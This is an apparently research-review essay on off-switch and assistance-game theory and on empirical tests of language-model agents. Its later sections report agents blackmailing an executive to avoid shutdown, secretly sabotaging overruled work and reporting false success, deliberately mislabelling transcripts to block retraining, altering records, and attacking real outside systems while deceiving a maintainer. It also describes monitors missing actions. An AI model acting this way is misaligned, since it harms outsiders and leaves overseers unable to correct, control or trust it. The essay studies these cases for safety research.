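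σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is what the robot gains because she is more likely to allow better plans, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty makes it less useful, because the robot then ignores good evidence about what its user wants. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty lost more value when the robot had more actions to choose from.

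Later papers examined the game's other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that its choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. The original game also assumes that interrupting the owner to ask loses no points. If it lost more than 4, the robot would clear the desk without asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not defer if it does not value learning, or if it is not certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

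### A mistake in the robot's model

The theorem about rational people assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when they are wrong. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 point and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action either earns 2 points or loses 50. But one robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ in its model.

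The faulty robot is still uncertain, because it thinks the risky action could be worth either 2 points or 54. Both are better than the safe action or shutting down, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. It can explain an order to shut down only as human error. It causes the 50-point loss in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected score by 2.5 points. No robot can earn more than 2, so the expected score is negative whatever the person does.

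Carey compares several remedies:

- Engineers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The person can then ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an expected score of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the button does not work, it takes that route.
- They give the robot a large reward for shutting down. Correct and faulty robots both shut down, and neither does anything useful.
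- They compensate the robot for shutting down with whatever it would otherwise have expected to earn. This works if avoiding the button has a small cost. It fails if avoiding the button brings even a trivial gain, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

A wrong prior can do the same damage as a wrong reward function. Suppose the designers of the coffee robot give it 99% confidence that its owner wants a clear desk, when the correct figure is 60%. Suppose also that she errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it clears the desk, even though acting is actually worth 2 and waiting 5.5.

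Carey does not dispute the theorem, but he objects that it guarantees nothing when the designers have made a mistake, which is when people most need a shutdown button. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) later listed conditions under which an agent in an assistance game would be safe in a related sense. These include that the agent can shut itself down, that it knows what the human has observed, and that the human does not request unnecessary shutdowns.

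### When the agent has learned enough

An agent that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned more. Suppose the coffee robot can read its owner's old messages about her desk, and a favourable message is four times as likely if she would welcome the tidying as if she would not. One favourable message raises the robot's confidence that she would from 60% to 86%, and a second raises it to 96%. If she errs 5% of the time, the robot still waits after the first message but acts after the second, because its chance of being wrong is now 4%, which is lower than hers.

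Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent in this position may do better by learning what it can from people and then ignoring their orders than by obeying them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a version of the problem. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, study those sources, and then decide for itself.

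If the robot has learned correctly, this does the owner no harm. After the second message, acting is worth about 9.2 points and waiting about 9.1, so she gains slightly when the robot goes ahead. But if the messages were sarcastic, or the robot misunderstood the way she writes, it would become confident of something false and treat her objections as mistakes. Some argue that the problem therefore adds little to Carey's, since the fault lies in the robot's model. Others reply that a willingness to accept correction was supposed to protect people from exactly this fault. They doubt that any learning procedure will be flawless, because behaviour alone does not identify preferences.

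### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters, but an advanced AI system may have seen much that the person has not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that is about to run code to delete files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

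| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code scores −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it scores 2, for an expected score of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The question then tells her that the code is new, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected score rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. In this example, the person is perfectly rational and the assistant wants only what she wants, yet they do best if it sometimes acts without asking her.

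Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision without any loss. They also show that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user at first sees only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2, and the assistant does best to ask about every piece of code. When she can see the full number, the assistant does best to run one type of code without asking, and the expected score rises from 1 to 4/3.

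Communication can have a similar effect. If the assistant can tell her everything it has seen, it can always defer to her. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, adding one more can change its best policy from always asking to hardly ever asking.

These results assume that the user and the assistant coordinate perfectly. A less sophisticated user might decide based on what she sees, without inferring anything from the assistant's decision to ask. Giving such a user more information can lower the expected score, so the assistant could have an incentive to keep her less informed. This incentive serves her interests in the game, but in practice, having less information would also make her less able to notice an error of the kind Carey describes.

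### Building houses in Minecraft

Researchers had tried assistance games only in very small problems, often with ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested them in a version of the building game *Minecraft* with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the person sees the plan. Both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

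PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced an assistant that gave no help. Early in training, the assistant mostly lost points when it placed or broke blocks, so it learned to do very little. Rewarding it only for its own blocks, together with some other changes, helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting and placing the blocks itself. When the designer replaces a shared reward with separate credit, the person can become an obstacle to the assistant instead of a partner.

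Their own algorithm separates prediction from choosing actions. One part of a neural network estimates which block the person wants at each location, and another predicts what the person will do next. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of actions, much as the chess and Go program AlphaZero does.

The assistant also needs a simulated person to train with. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. Simulated people that maximised reward built much faster than the real people and predicted their actions badly. Those that only imitated the recordings built too slowly. The best simulated people combined imitation with planning, and the researchers used one of these to compare three kinds of assistant.

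| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| predicts what the person would do next | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| also trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built one house repeatedly, alone and with different assistants, without knowing which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the remaining extra blocks.

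This is good evidence that an assistant can learn what someone wants by working alongside them, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. It is weaker evidence about the methods used to train chatbots, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to single building moves. They also did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. In every training game, the computer could score each block exactly against a plan. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing the plan with a written description of the task and having another language model judge success. That judge's mistakes would then affect the assistant's training.

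### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant might avoid having to infer goals by increasing what people are able to do. Researchers often measure this ability as empowerment, the amount of information that a person's actions carry about the state of the world a few steps later:

empowerment = I(her next H actions; the state after H steps)

Suppose a guest can go to any of four rooms and is equally likely to choose each. Her choice determines where she ends up, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If a robot blocks the doors so that she stays in the hallway whatever she tries, her empowerment is 0 bits. An assistant that maximises her empowerment therefore has a reason to open doors for her, even if it doesn't know which room she wants.

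Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how helping one person affects others nearby. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in a 5 × 5 grid containing walls and movable boxes. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped achieve it. In each of 400 random layouts, the researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the proportion of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

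| What the assistant can do | It maximises the user's empowerment | It infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. Some ended up standing on the cell the bystander was trying to reach. One left the bystander trapped in a corner by a box, because moving the box would not have helped the user.

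The assistant that inferred goals had the highest figure, and it repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was near. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, which they think removed the incentive to freeze anyone. So inferring what one person wants does not protect anyone else, and in this experiment it was worse than not inferring it. Someone whose wishes are left out of θ may also be an obstacle in an assistance game.

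Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective reduced the problem. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The new objective also significantly reduced the user's reward, and there is no obvious way to decide how much weight each person should get. The simulations are simple, and the bystanders in them never adapted to the assistant, whereas real bystanders might learn to avoid it or complain to its owner.

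Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) that even the person an AI serves may lose control over her future while still feeling in control, because the AI can change her intentions. In their simulations, an AI drastically changed people's values even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. Mitelut and his colleagues therefore want AI systems to do what people intend and, as a separate goal, to evaluate and protect people's long-term agency.

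### Advice that people come to rely on

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) examines how an AI system that only gives advice could take control from people as they gradually come to rely on it, even though they can ignore it. Someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may check them at first, then stop checking, and a year later be unable to find the way alone.

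Let ε be the fraction of a person's actions that follow the advice. After each message it changes as follows:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η measures how much the message builds reliance, for example through flattery, and δ is how fast reliance fades. The adviser earns the user's approval, which increases with her reliance on it. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer, with η = 0, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance.

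Oberman gives an example in which building reliance costs the adviser 0.1 points of approval now and raises ε by 0.01, starting from zero. That adds 0.01 points to every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no fading, the gain is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …)

In a 15-round session, 14 rounds remain after the first message, and the gain is 0.097, less than the cost. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.102, so the adviser starts to build reliance. If the relationship never ends, the adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds, until about 47% of the user's actions follow its advice. The reward is the same in all three cases, so testing the adviser in short sessions would not reveal the problem.

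Oberman then asks which safeguards work. Checking at the start that the adviser has little influence does not help, because the conversation changes that influence. An outside limit on ε caps how much control the user can lose from then on, but the adviser may still try to build reliance up to the limit. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure reverses decisions the user has already made on bad advice. The limit can also prevent helpful influence, and erasing memory removes the benefits of an adviser that remembers.

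The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out the possibility that people may use advice to form their own plans, change what they want, or lose skills through lack of practice. Its adviser also seeks approval, whereas an adviser in an assistance game would get no reward for approval itself. The assistance-game adviser might still make its user dependent if following its advice got her better results, unless θ gave some weight to her being able to manage without it.

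## How language-model agents treat people

Language models now give advice and also work as agents that run programs, send messages and use websites on someone's behalf. Nobody writes down a complete objective for such an agent. Its behaviour comes from training on human text, further training with rewards, and the instructions it receives. Researchers therefore have to work out from its behaviour what goals it pursues and what part people play in them.

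### What models pick up about people

Language models can tell people apart and adjust to them, as the therapy model did when it learned to encourage only susceptible users. They can also adjust to who will read an answer. In an investigation published in September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, paused the record of a cyberattack by Claude Mythos 5 at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read.

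Agents can also forecast how colleagues will react. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for a research team. The model had objected to an experiment on another model, and the project lead had overruled it. It reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and probably restart the job, so it interfered secretly instead. A model's written reasoning can be unreliable, but here the choice was consistent with the forecast. Such evidence shows that models use information about people, but not how they store it or whether anyone's welfare affects what they do.

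Agents' general statements about people are another kind of evidence. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their archive, exported in April 2026, held about 1.08 million posts and 1.11 million comments by 103,408 agents. They searched it for sentences that seemed to generalise about humans, such as "humans are ..." or "why do humans always ...", and found 17,343 candidates in about 1.4% of the posts. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, judged that 10,943 of these made a general claim about humans, and classified each claim as negative, neutral or positive. Three students independently labelled 280 of the candidates. GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority 90% of the time on whether a sentence made a general claim, and 88% of the time on how to classify the claim.

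Just over half of the accepted sentences described humans without rating them, for example as beings who crave attention, and 85% of these descriptions were neutral. The other 5,248 accepted sentences rated humans on one of four qualities.

| Quality | Share of rating sentences | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| competence | 68.5% | 53.4% | 5.5% | 9.6% |
| autonomy | 13.2% | 8.2% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
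| morality | 9.2% | 7.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| friendliness | 9.1% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 2.9% |

About 73% of the ratings were negative. The usual complaint was that people are slow, miss things and cannot check work at the speed of a machine. In a separate search for hostile posts, Xu and colleagues found a small set that presented people as obstacles. Some described human supervision as a weak checkpoint to get around, and others described users as operators whom an agent could manipulate. Because the researchers searched specifically for hostility, this set does not show how common it is. Such language shows some sign of spreading. Of 36 posts that used insults such as "meatbags" and received comments, 11 had comments that repeated the insult or a variant.

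It is unclear how much of this comes from the agents' owners, who can give an agent a persona or tell it what to post. A few prolific agents cannot explain the results, because the most active one wrote 2.9% of the accepted sentences and the ten most active wrote 14.3%. But many owners may have wanted a similar character, and observational data cannot separate the effect of their wishes from the models' own tendencies. Complaints about slow humans may also repeat what people write about one another. The posts, like models' answers about their values, are weak evidence of how agents act.

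### A blackmail test and its successors

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment on how language-model agents behave, placed models in a simulated company where they could read and act on internal emails. In one run, Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that the company would shut it down and others revealing an executive's affair, and it threatened to expose him. According to The Jerusalem Post, blackmail and similar misconduct appeared in up to 96% of tested scenarios, and were most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

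The executive was an obstacle to the model because the company could shut it down. But the model did not try to get rid of him. Its plan relied on his fear of exposure and his power to stop the shutdown, so it also used him as a means. To choose this plan, a model has to predict what a person fears.

Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic's Claude AI model* reports that experts are concerned about drawing conclusions from these highly artificial, constrained scenarios. Supplying a secret, a threat and a deadline makes blackmail much easier to think of than it would be in an ordinary office, so the 96% figure does not estimate how often agents blackmail people in real use. Even in these scenarios, however, the models were free to accept replacement, and they often didn't. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted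 to blackmail in this evaluation.

In 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures by inventing workplaces, having an AI auditor simulate the people and systems in them, and running each scenario 20 times per model. GPT-5.5 then classified the results. In the research-team scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11. In the run described above, it made the training ineffective and reported success, then admitted the truth when the project lead asked direct questions. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly in their combined 200 runs. Many of these ten blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.7 in two.

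In another scenario, a company founder called Marcus was closing down his startup and had paid himself $35,000. GPT-5.5, working on his laptop, helped him at the investors' expense. It sent them a figure that his lawyer had not approved, and later removed the payment from a company record when he asked it to. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board minutes to show approval for the payment. In some other runs, it worked against Marcus to protect the investors, warning them and his lawyer even after he had told it to stop acting. Lynch and colleagues think it should have refused to help and done nothing more.

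Models differed widely in how often they altered records to hide the evidence. DeepSeek V4 did it in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Opus 4.8 did it once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. These numbers don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers developed the scenarios by trying them on particular models. A low rate may mean only that they had not found a version that would make that model do it. In 12 of its 20 runs of the research-team scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test does not obviously explain the sabotage.

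Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which an autonomous agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. As with the executive, one person's decision blocked the agent, and the agent tried to change it by hurting that person.

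### Real systems and the people behind them

In the summer of 2026, testers found that agents had acted against outsiders during security exercises. Companies use these exercises to measure agents' hacking ability, usually with some safeguards switched off. The agent's task is to find a hidden piece of data on a target computer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July, and the company later found a fourth. In all four, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

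| Model | What it did | How it described the outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database | part of a simulated internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user records and deleted an account | real, but included in the exercise |
| an internal research model | broke into an unrelated organisation's system | other competitors' targets, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
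| an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | took control of an outside machine and read one person's private information | part of the exercise |

None of these plans required harm to anyone in particular. The agents wanted the hidden data, and the people whose records they copied were incidental to that search. In Quinn's terms, much of the harm to them was a side effect. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, gave them little attention. When Anthropic paused the record and asked, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. Asked next who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. It raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

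Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulations, but it changed its mind about Mythos 5 after further tests. When it showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. In one replay, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued the attack just as often. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was real stopped it from uploading the software by the original route.

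The company concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to suit what they were already doing, and pursued the task recklessly. It found no goal beyond the task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide anything. Tools for reading the models' internal states gave weak hints that Mythos 5 was less sure than it claimed that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic then simulated a similar exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In about three quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated everything as simulated. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. It never took a severely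 harmful action while writing that both were real. This suggests that any objective that includes people's welfare will fail to protect people whom the agent takes for fictional characters.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents acting more directly against people. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. This time the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

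In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, a change that a human maintainer had to approve. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to agree. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. He was both an obstacle who could block the change and a means of getting it approved, and the agent deceived him to try to get his approval.

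The same model had hidden nothing in Anthropic's incident. A likely reason is that nobody had to approve its software there, so it had no one to persuade. How an agent treats someone depends partly on that person's relation to the task, even when the model and kind of task are the same.

AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of the agent's attempt to complete its task. The task was hard, and in several runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing AISI's technical report, notes that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

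Outside experts interpret the case differently. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that people asked the systems to hack and they hacked, so talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers took routes nobody had authorised, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this. Both can be right, because Mitchell's point is about who is responsible and doesn't explain why the agent treated lying to a stranger as an acceptable way to solve an exercise.

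### An invented witness

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case that came to light in October 2026. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote a tip as a member of the public who might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

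Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police had marked the tip as spam and never investigated it, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's report also describes models that exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions on paid data. The company switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

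The false tip would have deceived any detective who believed it, but the model gained nothing from being believed, because its task was complete once it had filled in the form. The detectives and the victim's family were background to that task. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the model would have intended to mislead them only if misleading them was part of what it was trying to achieve. Even as a side effect, a false tip can waste as much police time as a deliberate hoax.

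Haiku 4.5 was also the first Claude model to pass the blackmail evaluation completely. Training had removed one way of mistreating people, but the model still did not generally account for who its actions would affect.

### When models refuse or stop

All this evidence comes from settings where researchers were looking for harmful behaviour or had removed safeguards. Models have also declined harmful ways of reaching a goal, as GPT-4o did when Thorstad asked it about curing cancer by giving everyone tumours. In the scenario with Marcus, GPT-5.5 sometimes recognised that the figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. Anthropic also simulated part of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked the simulated company, although the task had no honest solution.

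Models also respond to permission. When Anthropic replayed the incident with Claude Opus 4.7, the model interacted with the real company's system in about 69% of runs. A notice on that system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was read-only. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model already treated it as real.

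After the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, it tried to end the task. A fault in the testing software prevented this, and the model tried seven more times during the session. When Anthropic gave the internal research model an approved way to report that the task had failed, the model always used it within four steps of losing its target. Without that option, it usually continued. Even after recognising a real company, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays.

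Serious misconduct seems rare outside such tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other evaluations, and found no further incidents as bad as the four. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two in a million completions and circumvention of restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000. But monitors can miss things. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

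### Task, role or training reward

The simplest explanation of the harmful cases is that the agents were pursuing their tasks and people happened to be in the way, useful or irrelevant. AISI and Anthropic both favour this explanation for their incidents. If it is right, an agent will leave people alone when it can finish or abandon the task acceptably, as the research model did once it had a way out. The explanation doesn't require a general desire for power, so these cases provide little evidence about whether most goals lead to power-seeking.

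But task pursuit doesn't explain everything. In some of AISI's runs, the agent acted against outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended. Models also sometimes work against their task. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers said that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of its answers. When they said instead that the label "compliant" would have this effect, it did so in 17%.

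Some of the judges wrote that they were giving the wrong label to stop developers from training models to obey harmful requests. They were deceiving the developers who would rely on the label in order to protect people or AI systems they believed were at risk. Several Claude models sometimes did this even when they could decline to answer. So concern for others can also lead an agent to treat someone as an obstacle, in this case the people responsible for its training.

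A second explanation is that models imitate characters in the text they learned from. Anthropic now attributes the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. A threatened machine with a compromising secret is a familiar plot in the text that models are trained to continue. The false tip fits this explanation too, because the person who fills in a tip form is normally a witness. Posts on Moltbook about escaping human control also resemble much science fiction.

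Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers also found a pattern inside an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they labelled "desperation". It rose under pressure and made both blackmail and cheating on a coding task more likely. The model may have learned the pattern from descriptions of desperate people, but the pattern could also help it pursue a failing task. Later Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in the test, but this does not confirm that stories caused the behaviour, because training can suppress a behaviour whatever its cause. Imitation explains the choice of blackmail better than it explains why Mythos 5 spent more than a thousand steps trying to publish one piece of software.

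The third explanation is that training rewards finishing tasks so strongly that models learn to get past whatever prevents it. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that change how models are trained. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks where it could cheat. The model then hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. In the simulated attack on Hugging Face, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit faulty rewards attacked the company in 38% of runs, while the ordinary models did so in none.

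Rewarding models for stopping has the opposite effect. Anthropic has built training tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately and that reward a model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made models lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the finished model averaged about 4.1, while a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8.

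This evidence does not prove that rewards caused the incidents. Milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause. Many training tasks also take place in simulations, so a model can learn to assume that the people it meets are not real, which is true in the simulations but not on the internet.

The explanations are compatible, since an agent could become persistent through rewards and learn to lie and threaten from human text. But they suggest different remedies. If the agent only lacked a clear statement of its task's limits, a reminder should be enough. When Anthropic inserted a reminder into the record of Mythos 5's attack, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If it had taken three more steps after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.
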